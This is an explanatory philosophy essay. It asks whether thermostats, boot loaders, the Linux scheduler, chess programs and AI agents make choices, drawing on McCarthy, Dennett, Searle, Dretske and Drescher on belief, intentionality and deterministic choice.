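# Which systems make choices: thermostats, computers, AI models and the threshold for moral decision-making

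## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine makes a choice?

A computer can hold two operating systems, such as Windows and Linux, but usually runs only one at a time. At startup, a small program called the boot loader starts one of them. GNU GRUB, a common boot loader on Linux machines, shows a menu, counts down, and starts the default entry if nobody presses a key. According to GNU's *Simple configuration handling*, the countdown lasts five seconds unless the owner changes it. One line in a settings file determines the default. It can hold an entry's position in the menu (counting from zero), an entry's name, or an instruction to start the last saved entry. If nobody edits that line, it holds a 0, and the computer starts the first entry. An owner who leaves during the countdown and returns to find Linux running may well say that the computer chose Linux.

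Researchers in several fields study whether such a remark is ever literally true, and of which machines. Philosophers of action ask how doing something differs from merely having it happen in one's body. Philosophers of free will ask what kind of control a chooser needs. Computer scientists and ethicists now ask both questions about machines, partly because machines do work that used to require human judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that computers in a number of countries handle much of the process of issuing decisions on student loans, social benefits and speeding tickets. Nobody disputes that these machines produce one result rather than another, but people disagree about what else must be true for the result to count as the machine's own choice, and what further conditions must be met before anyone could fairly blame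 the machine for it.

### Why "the computer chose" comes so easily

Engineers have described computers as making choices from the start. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a type of machine order that compares the numbers in two memory boxes. If the first number is larger, the machine goes on to the next order; if not, it jumps to an order stored elsewhere. Shannon called this a "decision" and wrote that it lets the machine "choose from alternative procedures", although comparing two numbers is among the simplest things a computer does. He used "strategy" just as broadly, for any process for choosing a chess move. One of his examples is to number the legal moves and take the first, much as the GRUB boot loader starts the first operating system on its list by default. Another is to take a legal move at random. His "choose" therefore covers taking the first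 option on a list, picking at random, and searching through many positions for the best continuation.

The habit persists in the Linux kernel documentation, where *EEVDF Scheduler* describes a procedure that "picks" tasks. A scheduler is the part of an operating system that determines which program gets the processor next. For each waiting task, it keeps a figure called lag, which is positive if the task has had less than its fair share of processor time and negative if it has had more. The scheduler skips every task with a negative lag, calculates a "virtual deadline" for each of the others, and runs the one with the earliest deadline. Suppose a music player has a lag of 2, a browser a lag of 6, and a backup job a lag of −5. The backup job is skipped. If the music player's deadline is 12 and the browser's is 30, the music player runs, even though the browser is owed more time. The procedure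 uses only subtraction and comparison. Yet the same page describes a rule that stops tasks from "exploiting the system" by sleeping briefly to clear a negative lag. This wording attributes the scheming to the task, though a programmer might well have written the task to do that on purpose.

People without an engineering background also tend to explain behaviour by mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes this as a "pervasive tendency", strong enough that people read beliefs and desires into the movements of animated objects on a screen. The word "agent" has also long been used loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces its first use in English to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that can act on matter, a sense that covers both acids and boot loaders.

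Still, people can say that something "chose" without meaning that it made a choice. "The river chose the lower channel" only describes where the water went. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, two professors at Iowa State University, studied how often news writing humanises AI and, according to News From The States, were surprised to find that it did not typically do so. Even a verb like "learns", read in context, did not always imply that the technology was like a person. "The computer chose Linux" could likewise mean that something going on in the computer resembles human choosing, or just that Linux started, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone.

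### Selecting, choosing and answering for it

One part of the question is whether the system *selects*. Selection here means any process by which one of several possible outputs follows from an input, and it doesn't imply a mind. A boot loader selects, and so does a coin sorter, since coins of different widths fall into different slots.

Whether a system *chooses* is a separate question from whether it selects. A choice is a selection that we can rightly credit to the system as its own act, and the main dispute is over what this requires. The distinction applies even to people, who everyone agrees can choose. When a woman walks out into the sun, her pupils narrow. Something in her body has selected one of many possible widths according to the brightness of the light, but nobody would say that she chose the width. If she then puts on sunglasses, she did choose to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia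 of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) draws the same contrast between deciding to pick up a cup of coffee and having one's heart beat.

A further question is whether the system can be *morally answerable* for the choice. According to an entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which a fire does not. If the cat ignores a wary sparrow and goes for a fledgling, many people would say the cat made a choice, but very few would think it had done something wrong. Similarly, an adult who is fully hallucinating may do just what she wants with nothing in her way, and we would still hesitate to hold her to account for it.

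Other writers use these terms differently, which can mislead. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built an early chatbot in the 1960s, distinguished deciding from choosing in his 1976 book. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes deciding as a computational activity that can be programmed, and choosing as a product of judgment that can include emotion and other things that do not reduce to mathematics. In that usage, the boot loader decides but never chooses. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) draws a slightly different contrast, between a computer's calculation towards a binary decision and a human's judgment towards a moral choice. Making a choice and making a moral choice are separate thresholds, and a machine might conceivably cross one without the other. For example, a program could choose a chess move in the fullest sense with nothing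 moral at stake.

Weizenbaum also recommended that people never let computers make important decisions. By Front Porch Republic's account, he held to this while granting that a computer might one day develop a sense of itself and even count as "a kind of animal". Whether machines make choices is a separate question from what we should hand over to them. Somebody could agree with Weizenbaum's recommendation and still believe that machines make choices, or believe that they make none and hand over the work anyway.

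### The cases

Any account of choice has to say something about systems like these:

- A thermostat with its dial at 20 degrees, which switches the heating on when the room falls below that and off again when the room is warm. The computer scientist John McCarthy credited even this device with beliefs.
- The boot loader, which starts the default operating system after five seconds if nobody presses a key.
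- The scheduler, which runs whichever eligible task has the earliest deadline.
- A chess program that searches. It works through its legal moves and the opponent's replies, scores the positions that result, and plays the move that leaves it best off against the best reply.
- A table of stored moves that plays identically. It finds the current position in a list and makes the move written next to it.
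- An AI agent, meaning an AI model (usually a language model) that carries out tasks in many steps with tools. A clinic tells it to pick and install an operating system for its servers, where a bad pick exposes patient records.
- A person with the same job at the same clinic.

One of the two chess players searches through possible moves, and the other looks up its move in a table. In Shannon's small illustration of search, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program rates each move on the assumption that Black will make the reply that leaves White worst off. White's moves are then worth +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the one worth +1. The table involves no such comparison, only a stored move for each position. Shannon described such a "dictionary" himself, put its size at roughly 10<sup>43</sup> entries, and dismissed it as unfeasible, so it will remain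 a thought experiment. In principle, someone could fill in the table by running the search program on every possible position and recording its move each time. As long as the program contains no element of chance, it always makes the same move in the same position, so an opponent looking only at the board could never tell the program from the table. Anyone who thinks that the program chooses and the table doesn't must therefore hold that choice depends on what happens inside. Someone who thinks that only outward behaviour counts has to say either that both choose or that neither does.

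In the clinic, the AI agent's job ends as the boot loader's does, with one operating system running and another not. But the agent may first read documentation, compare several candidates and write out its reasons, which is much closer to how the human administrator would work. Suppose the agent and the administrator choose the same system and give the same written justification, and the same security hole later lets a stranger read the records. Most of us would want to ask the administrator what she was thinking. It is much less clear whether there is any point in asking the agent, or what would have to be different about the agent to make asking worthwhile.

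### The terms

In the broad sense, we can call anything that brings about a change in something else an agent. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly, for things that act intentionally. In the sense that matters for these cases, an *agent* is a system that acts towards goals based on how it takes the world to be. The industry calls one kind of product an "AI agent", but that doesn't show whether the product is an agent in this sense.

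Beliefs, desires and intentions are *intentional states*, a technical term that means only that they are about something. The administrator believes that the old system has stopped getting security updates, wants the records to be safe, and intends to install a replacement on Friday. An intentional *action* is one that somebody does on purpose, and a single event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency gives the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. She meant only to turn on the light, but on the standard view she also alerted the burglar. Likewise, if the administrator installs the system on purpose and exposes the records without meaning to, she has done both.

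*Free will* has meant many things, but according to Lumen Learning's *Freedom of the Will*, most philosophers who write about it today mean the control over one's actions that a person needs in order to deserve praise or blame for them. *Determinism* is the thesis that the earlier state of a system, together with its laws, fixes everything it does next. Applied to the whole world, it means that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. The boot loader is a small example of a deterministic system, since it starts the same operating system whenever the settings file is the same and no one presses a key. *Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this, and both sides are arguing mainly about human beings.

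A *moral agent* is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible. *Moral responsibility* applies to particular acts. Roughly, a person is responsible when something she does voluntarily has a morally significant outcome that makes praise or blame appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing gives the example of a bystander who sees someone drowning. We are likely to praise her if she pulls the person out and may blame her if she refuses to help. A moral agent is not responsible for everything that follows from her acts. If the administrator could not have known about the security hole, we would tend to excuse her, but she would still be a moral agent.

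A *moral patient* is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Most adults are both moral patients and moral agents, so the two are easy to confuse, but an infant is a moral patient and not yet a moral agent. Hurting a six-month-old wrongs the child herself, apart from any distress it causes her parents. If she grabs her father's glasses and breaks them, she has done nothing wrong, because she cannot yet act rightly or wrongly. It is harder to find a human being who is a moral agent but not a moral patient, and some philosophers think every moral agent must also be a moral patient. Others allow that a machine could be morally responsible for what it does even though nothing done to it would wrong it.

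## Does a thermostat believe or want anything?

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is cold, which looks a little like wanting the room warm and noticing that it isn't. If the thermostat literally wants and notices these things, even one of the simplest machines on our list has some of what it takes to be an agent. Otherwise, we need to know what a machine would have to be like to literally want or notice something.

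McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, defended the literal description, at least for a very short list of beliefs.

### Three beliefs and one goal

On his account, saying that a machine believes something is *legitimate* when the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it. Hearing that a colleague believes the office is too cold tells us something about what she has noticed and what she is likely to do next. "The thermostat believes the room is too cold" gives us the same sort of information about the thermostat.

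Saying that a machine has beliefs can be legitimate without being very useful. Such talk is most useful for things whose workings we hardly know, but it is most straightforward for machines we understand well, such as thermostats and operating systems, because we can see exactly what we are claiming. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs the idea of belief to understand a thermostat, and that he said thermostats have beliefs partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy.

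John McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He credits it with three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and with one goal, that the room should be OK. With the dial at 20 degrees and the room at 18, it is in its too-cold state and signals the furnace. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't need the concept of cold, because "too cold" is our label for one of its states.

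McCarthy writes a proposed set of beliefs as a predicate, *B*(*s*, *p*), which is true when the machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Anybody can make up such a predicate, so he gives criteria for judging one. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and should change for sensible reasons, such as a new observation, and the machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two predicates account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes equally well, and one gives it only some of the beliefs that the other does, we should prefer the smaller one. By this rule a stone has no beliefs, because it doesn't change or do anything that beliefs would help explain. Complexity is not the main factor, since a car is more complex than a thermostat, but McCarthy found it hard to say what a car might believe.

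He also gave a practical example from his own house. The upstairs was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Describing the system in terms of believing and trying let him sort the possible faults before anyone opened anything. Programmers do the same with operating systems. If a user's program won't run, they might suspect that the system believes he has just had his turn or has used up his quota. If a bug left a music player's lag at −5 forever, the Linux scheduler would never run it, and a programmer might well say that the scheduler thinks the player has had more than its share.

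The case that a thermostat has beliefs is stronger than it first sounds, but it does little to show that a thermostat makes choices. McCarthy suggests that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. The thermostat's three beliefs are all about the room, and none are about what it will do or could do instead.

### Three ways to predict a thermostat

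The philosopher Daniel Dennett came to a similar view by asking how we predict what things will do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, and all of them work on a thermostat.

When we take the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals shrink by different amounts as they cool, so the strip bends until it touches a contact and closes a circuit. Someone who knows the metals and the dimensions can calculate when this will happen.

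With the *design stance*, we ignore the strip and assume that the device will do what its makers designed it to do. If the dial is at 20, we predict that the heating will come on when the room gets colder than that. The same prediction holds for an electronic thermostat, which has no strip. It fails if glue has jammed the mechanism, and then we have to go back to physics.

When we take the *intentional stance*, we treat the device as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given where it is, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, we say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 17, so we predict that it will turn on the heating.

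We don't need the intentional stance to predict what a thermostat will do, since the design stance gives the same answer more simply. For a chess program, the intentional stance is often the only practical option. Few of us could trace the program's calculations, but we can predict that it won't take our knight if doing so would lose it a rook. A typical position has many legal moves, of which Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering.

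Dennett claims that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour across a large range of cases, and that there is nothing more to being a believer. One objection is that the stance seems to work on anything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and invented beliefs to fit, so the stance gave us no new predictive power.

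A harder objection is that whether treating something as a believer helps us predict it depends on how clever we are. An engineer gains nothing by treating a thermostat as a believer, and a Martian who could predict every particle in a human body would gain nothing by treating us as believers. This would seem to imply that we believe things only from the viewpoint of slower minds. Dennett replies that the Martian would be missing something real. Suppose it predicts every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could have placed the same order with different movements, or somebody else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A Martian who didn't see this would have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. The philosopher Christian List has since used the stance's success as evidence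 of agency, and others have turned it into formal tests.

McCarthy makes a similar point on a much smaller scale. Possible thermostats measure temperature in different ways, but the three beliefs and the goal stay much the same across all of them. Within any one thermostat, though, the beliefs explain little. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes that explaining behaviour by beliefs is justified only where no single mechanism covers the same range of behaviour. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, but each time it does what it thinks will get it food. A physiologist would be unlikely to find one chemical process behind all of these episodes and no others. A thermostat turns on the heating the same way every time, when the strip bends and closes the circuit, so saying "it wanted the room warmer"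 groups together only what that mechanism already covers.

Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case of a believer as could hold our attention. He says even "the room is too cold" credits it with too much, since it has no concept of a room or of heat. At most it believes that *A* is too *F*, and that if it wants *A* to be less *F* it should do *K*. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if we attached it to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train with other attachments. Its insides would not have to change, so nothing in them makes its states about temperature in particular.

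Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are. He adds some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It can also choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives its inner states more functions and makes the device harder to use for another job. A machine that can recognise shivering people and shop for fuel would be of little use for controlling a train. Eventually we can't think of anywhere else it would work, and then, according to Dennett, we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

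Dennett holds that thermostats and humans lie on one continuum, with "no magic moment" at which belief begins. But he adds that humans are so much further along it that we learn very little about how a person works inside by understanding a thermostat.

### Thermostats and livers

The philosopher John Searle thought this whole approach was mistaken from the start. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) quotes McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs, and asks the reader to consider it seriously. Beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he asks whether the lump of metal on the wall could have any of these. The study of the mind is supposed to find "what distinguishes the mind from thermostats and livers," so he argues that it would lose its subject if thermostats had beliefs too.

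Searle includes the liver because he thinks we can describe almost anything as processing information, even a stomach. If such a description were enough to give something a mind, anyone could choose to treat a hurricane as having a mind and a person as having none. So the difference between things with minds and things without them has to lie in the things themselves.

Searle accepts that people say such things as "the door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell". We make tools to serve our purposes, so we naturally describe them in terms of those purposes. The marks "11" on a calculator's display stand for a number because the calculator's makers and users take them that way. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality. A person's thoughts have *original* intentionality, which means they are about something whether or not anybody interprets them. In Searle's view, everything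 a computer seems to mean comes from the people who program and use it.

His argument for this is the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese characters. He follows the rules to match them by shape to other characters, which he passes back out. To the people outside, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he understands none of the conversation. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

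Searle considered a proposal similar to Dennett's improved thermostat. According to the robot reply, as he called it, a computer placed inside a robot with a camera and arms would understand. Searle responds by imagining himself in the computer's place. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of the ones he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know that and is still matching shapes. If he is right, giving the thermostat an eye and a fuel budget makes it more capable but adds nothing to what its states mean *to it*.

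McCarthy (1980) replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that Searle had misunderstood him. He had never held that all machinery has beliefs, and he excluded telephones, light switches and calculators. In his view, we should credit a system with beliefs only when doing so is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, and when the beliefs satisfy suitable axioms. He thought thermostats sometimes qualify, as when we tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", so that it turns off the furnace. The child already understands how a person can be fooled, and can use that to predict what the device will do. McCarthy defends including such a trivial case by comparing it to counting 0 and 1 as numbers. We wouldn't need a number system if no collection ever had more than one thing in it, but leaving out 0 and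 1 would make the system worse.

McCarthy used Stevenson's story of Jekyll and Hyde to discuss the Chinese room. He argued that if Searle memorised the rulebook and ran the process in his head, Searle (Mr. Hyde) would not understand Chinese, but the process (Dr. Jekyll) might, provided it met certain other conditions.

I think the reply answers the objection about livers better than the one about borrowing. Strict rules about which systems have beliefs do avoid the conclusion that minds are everywhere. But if we ascribe a belief to the thermostat because it best expresses what *someone* knows, the belief seems to depend on who is describing the thermostat. The child needs the word "thinking" and the engineer doesn't, whereas Searle wanted a difference that doesn't depend on the observer.

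McCarthy also doesn't address whether the mistake caused by the candle is the thermostat's own. When the flame heats the strip, the strip bends exactly as a hot strip should. We say the thermostat has been fooled only because people gave it the job of tracking the room's temperature. If someone used the same device to detect candles, its response would be correct. Its mistakes, like its meanings, therefore seem to depend on the purposes people give it.

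McCarthy (1986), in a letter to Dennett, drew an analogy with codebreaking that could serve as a further answer. A coded message could in principle have two quite different solutions that both make sense, but this almost never happens unless the message is very short. A three-letter message might decode as "cat" or "dog", but a long one has only one reading, and the codebreaker who finds it can be confident that it is right. In notes on Searle from the same year, McCarthy (1986) put the length at which a simple substitution cipher has a single solution at around 20 letters. A thermostat is like the three-letter message because we can read its states as being about temperature, water or speed, whereas a reasonably elaborate robot would admit only one reading in terms of beliefs and goals.

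This counts against the idea that we can read whatever we like into a complicated machine. It is a weaker reply to the objection that the machine's meaning is borrowed from people. A coded letter has one correct reading because its writer meant something by it, yet the letter itself understands nothing.

Searle accepts that a machine could think, since he regards human beings as machines, and he compares thought to photosynthesis, which depends on particular chemical processes. But he doesn't say which brain processes produce meaning, so we can't use his view to judge whether a new kind of machine thinks, except to say that its program alone will never settle the matter.

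### Who gave the strip its job?

The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that the computers of his day had only the meanings people gave them, but he thought a system's relation to the world could give it meanings of its own. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, discuss a 1985 version of his view, in which a person's belief that dogs are animals is causally linked to dogs because seeing or hearing one can call it up, while a line of code recording the same fact has no such link. Hauser objected that this standard would make most of the words in Helen Keller's books meaningless, since she was deaf and blind. He also thought that a calculator able to count its own key presses would have enough contact with the world to mean numbers by its numerals.

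A thermostat does better than most computers by this standard because its link to temperature is direct. Cold air bends its metal strip. If such a link were enough for meaning, the thermostat's states would have a little meaning of their own.

Dretske's fuller account, in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, requires more, because he worried that what a state means might have nothing to do with what it causes. In a passage that *It Is What You Think* quotes, he gives the example of a brick that breaks a window. The brick was made in Hoboken, but that is irrelevant to why the window broke. The bent strip closes the circuit because of its shape, and the fact that the bend also indicates cold may be just as irrelevant.

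Dretske's solution is to separate two questions. The first is why the heating came on at noon. It came on because the temperature dropped, which he calls the *triggering* cause. The second is why a drop in temperature turns on the heating at all, when the thermostat's strip could have been wired to a doorbell. The *structuring* cause explains this, and what a state indicates can make a difference here.

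Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever only when a light is on. At first, some state in the rat's brain registers the light but has no effect on whether it presses. After enough trials, that state makes the rat press. If the state had indicated footsteps in the corridor instead, pressing in response to it would not have reliably brought food, and the connection would not have formed. So the state now makes the rat press *because* it indicates the light. For Dretske, this is how a belief can explain behaviour as a reason. The rat's desire for food is also part of the explanation, since the food would not have reinforced the pressing if the rat hadn't wanted it.

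The thermostat's strip also has its job because of what it indicates. But an engineer connected it to the boiler because she knew it tracked temperature, so the reason was hers and not something the thermostat had learned. Dretske says much the same about inherited reflexes. When the woman walks out into the sun, the signal from her eyes narrows her pupils because of what happened to her ancestors, not because of anything she learned.

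A trained neural network looks more like the rat. It consists of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. A training procedure sets these connections by running the network on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting each connection slightly to reduce the error. Suppose a clinic trains a network to detect break-ins from its server logs, and one unit happens to respond to logins from unfamiliar places. Such logins often accompany break-ins, so training strengthens the unit's connection to the alarm. No engineer chose that connection, and the engineers may not know it exists. The unit helps trigger the alarm because of what it indicates, as Dretske required.

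The clinic decided what would count as an error, much as the experimenter decided what the rat had to do for its food. A bigger difference is that food rewarded the rat because the rat was hungry. It is hard to find anything comparable to hunger in the network, since the error is a number that the training procedure calculates from the clinic's labels. Dretske's account therefore makes it easier to credit a network with something like beliefs than with wants.

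It is also debatable whether the network learns through training or whether training is just how people manufacture it. Suppose the clinic copies the finished connections onto a second machine that has never been trained. Both machines raise the same alarms for the same logs. If the copy has no reasons of its own, then two machines that are alike inside and out differ in whether they have beliefs. If it does have its own reasons, then a system can get them from somebody else's work, and the fact that an engineer designed the thermostat seems a weaker reason to deny that it has beliefs.

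Dretske's earlier complaint also arises for a language model trained only on text. The clinic's network has states that track actual logins, while the language model's states primarily track which words tend to follow which. Whether any of the language model's states can be a belief about servers depends on how much direct contact with a thing is needed to have beliefs about it. Helen Keller's books suggest that it may be less than Dretske supposed.

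## What must happen inside a machine for it to choose rather than react?

A system can have beliefs and wants and still act without choosing. When a doctor taps a man's knee, the man may believe his leg is about to kick and want it to stay still, but it kicks anyway. So even if a thermostat believes the room is too cold, we still need to know how it gets from that belief to turning on the heating, and whether that amounts to choosing.

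### Working out what would happen

The AI researcher Gary Drescher distinguishes *situation-action machines* from *choice machines*. A situation-action machine has rules of the form "in situation X, do A". In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview in Reason, Dennett compares this to keeping a list in your wallet, checking it whenever an important decision comes up, and doing what it says if the conditions match, without knowing why. A choice machine works out the probable outcome of each of several actions and picks one according to how much it values the outcomes.

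A choice machine can be deterministic. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) imagines a virtual world inside a computer. The program specifies how the world starts and how to calculate everything that happens next, so the world can have only one history. An agent in this world has some fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It values the fruit and not the fall, so it moves right.

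Drescher treats choosing as a computation in which a machine selects an action according to how desirable things would be if it took that action. On this view, the agent chose to go right even though its program had already settled that it would, just as a computer really adds up a list of numbers even though the total was settled in advance. The sum of 17, 25 and 8 was 50 before anyone typed them in, but the machine still has to add them to find the total. The comparison with addition doesn't settle whether the agent could really have gone left.

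The agent never goes left, but its reasoning about going left keeps it from falling. An agent that moved at random would sometimes go over the cliff, and so might a fatalist that saw no point in reasoning. Drescher admits that he has no full theory of what makes it true that something *would* happen if an agent did what it is certain not to do. He argues instead from examples that he thinks a good theory would have to fit.

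### McCarthy's rule

John McCarthy was generous in crediting thermostats with beliefs, but he set a stricter standard for choice. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides the mechanism behind an action into two parts. One part computes the available actions and what each would lead to. The other part decides which result is preferable and performs the action that leads to it. If an actor has just two possible actions, *a1* and *a2*, in a situation *s*, the rule is:

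*Do a1 if Result(a1, s) is preferred to Result(a2, s); otherwise, do a2.*

Result(*a1*, *s*) is the situation that *a1* would produce. McCarthy's example is greedy John, who prefers any situation in which he has more money. Action A1 would leave him with $2 million and action A2 with $1 million, so he prefers the result of A1 and, under the rule, does A1. If A1 would leave him with only half a million, he would do A2 under the same rule. If both actions would leave him equally rich and he cares about nothing else, he doesn't prefer the result of A1, so he does A2 simply because it comes last in the rule.

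The first part of the mechanism only works out what would follow from each action. John's choice remains undecided until the second part selects an action. An observer who knows John's preferences and expectations can predict his choice perfectly, but John still reaches A1 by considering A2 as well. McCarthy thinks our feeling of freedom comes from being able to observe, in ourselves, the stage when the options are laid out but we haven't yet decided. A machine can follow the rule without observing this stage or being able to talk about it.

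John compares partial descriptions of the future, which McCarthy calls elements of a space of "approximate situations". In John's case each contains only a sum of money, so he could be wrong about what will happen. Even if A1 would bankrupt him, he has still chosen it, because he acted on a comparison of the results he expected.

McCarthy calls this "free will", but he means less by it than most philosophers do. He leaves out praise and blame, which he says need more structure, such as a notion of good and bad actions. His rule is best read as an account of what it takes to make a choice at all. He says the rule corresponds roughly to what Drescher, in a 1991 book, called the "prediction-value paradigm", which Drescher contrasted with situation-action laws.

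### The same moves from a table

McCarthy applies the rule to noughts and crosses. Suppose crosses hold the top-left and top-middle squares, noughts hold the middle-left and centre, and it is crosses' turn. A typical program considers each of the five empty squares. Taking the top-right square would win at once. Taking any other square except middle-right would let noughts complete the middle row on the next turn. The program compares these results and takes the top-right square.

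Noughts and crosses is so small that a program could play it without comparing moves. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, which allows at most 3<sup>9</sup>, or 19,683, arrangements, and many of those can't occur in a real game. Someone could list the best move for each arrangement, and the program would look up the current position and play the move listed there. It would make the same moves in every game as a program that searches, but McCarthy says that only the one that searches has free will in his sense. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system chooses, because systems that behave identically can work differently inside.

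Such a table is only a thought experiment for the full game of chess, but the computer scientist Ken Thompson built chess programs that use one when five or fewer pieces remain. By McCarthy's standard, a program that searches until five pieces remain and then switches to the table chooses its moves only before the switch, even though its moves may well be better afterward. McCarthy conjectured that a program must look ahead to play the whole game successfully. He wrote this before neural networks became strong players, and whether they look ahead is an empirical question.

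Filling in the table did involve choice, because somebody had to compare the moves. Engineers often build machines this way. *Designing Effective Policies for Minimal Agents* (Broda and Hogger, 2006) presents a method for giving a simple agent a set of condition-action rules. The designers evaluate possible sets of rules by the rewards they would bring, and the agent only applies the set it is given. Its actions depend on a comparison of consequences that it didn't make itself.

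This description seems right for a table that someone else filled in, but less clearly right for a program that fills in its own. Suppose a program spends an hour in January searching every position in noughts and crosses, saves the results, and plays from them for the rest of the year. An administrator who decides on Monday to install a new system on Friday doesn't need to weigh the options again on Friday, and we would still say she chose it. By the same reasoning, the program's moves in December seem to carry out choices it made in January.

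### How to tell from the outside

If choice depends on structure, it may be hard to tell whether an animal chooses, since we can't read its program. McCarthy thought that almost no animal behaviour involves comparing consequences, and he proposed an experiment that might prove him wrong about apes.

An ape can push a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off one side of a shelf or the other. The prize then hits a baffle, which deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus, so it could work out where each push would send the prize. But with a single baffle, it might just memorise which way to push for each of the few settings, so success wouldn't show that it had worked anything out.

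McCarthy therefore suggests six baffles, each with two settings, which gives 64 combinations. The experimenter trains the ape on 32 of these and tests it on the other 32. If it gets the new ones right without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks we could reasonably conclude that it predicts the bounces. An ape that guessed would have about one chance in four billion of getting all 32 right.

The layout of the baffles would matter a great deal. If the last baffle alone determined who got the prize, an ape could pass by learning to watch that one. Even with a good layout, the experiment gives only indirect evidence about structure. It works because a table is no help with a situation that isn't in it, but an ape that had memorised all 64 combinations would do just as well as one that followed the bounces.

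McCarthy suggested looking inside a frog's brain to tell whether it chooses between flies. A frog that sees two flies and catches one probably reacts directly to what it sees. But suppose part of its brain responds differently to the taste of different flies, and also becomes weakly active when the frog only sees a fly. We could read this as the frog imagining the taste. If the frog did this for each fly in turn and then consistently went for the one with a certain taste, McCarthy would accept that it was choosing.

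An animal can fail McCarthy's test and still have wants. A cat might get its food in many ways, each a direct reaction to some sight or smell. Bennett looks for this kind of variety in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* before crediting an animal with beliefs and wants, but the cat can show it without ever comparing the consequences of two actions. If the cat ignores a wary sparrow and goes after a fledgling, it meets McCarthy's test only if it considered what would happen if it went for the sparrow.

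### The thermostat, the boot loader and the scheduler

A thermostat is a situation-action machine. When the room is too cold it turns the heating on, and nothing in it represents what the room would be like if it didn't. *The Road to Wanting*, an online essay, illustrates this with a thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 67°F, below the temperature on the dial. The thermostat keeps the heater running and doesn't detect a problem when the reading fails to rise, because it never predicted that the room would get warmer.

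A system can have several options available without choosing among them. The boot loader has a menu, but the menu is there for the person at the keyboard. If that person does nothing, the boot loader starts the default system, even if that system is broken and the other one works.

The scheduler is harder to classify because it does compare numbers. It picks the music player over the browser because a deadline of 12 comes before a deadline of 30. McCarthy (2000) describes a chess program in much the same way: it scores each legal move and takes the one with the highest score. He says the program has a little free will because it considers alternatives, while a car has none.

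The chess program's score rates the position that a move would lead to. The scheduler's deadline of 12 only records when the music player is due for a turn, and doesn't show whether the music would stutter if the browser went first. A scheduler that followed McCarthy's rule might estimate that running the browser first would leave a 20-millisecond gap in the music, and that running the music player first would make a web page appear 5 milliseconds late. It would compare these outcomes and run the music player. The real scheduler also runs the music player, but without estimating either effect.

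McCarthy also considers a looser version of his rule, in which an actor can prefer one action to another without regard to results. The real scheduler meets this version, since we can say that it prefers running whatever has the earliest deadline. But McCarthy doubts the looser rule because he can't see how to represent our ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between results. For example, someone who would rather walk than drive usually wants to get exercise or save petrol.

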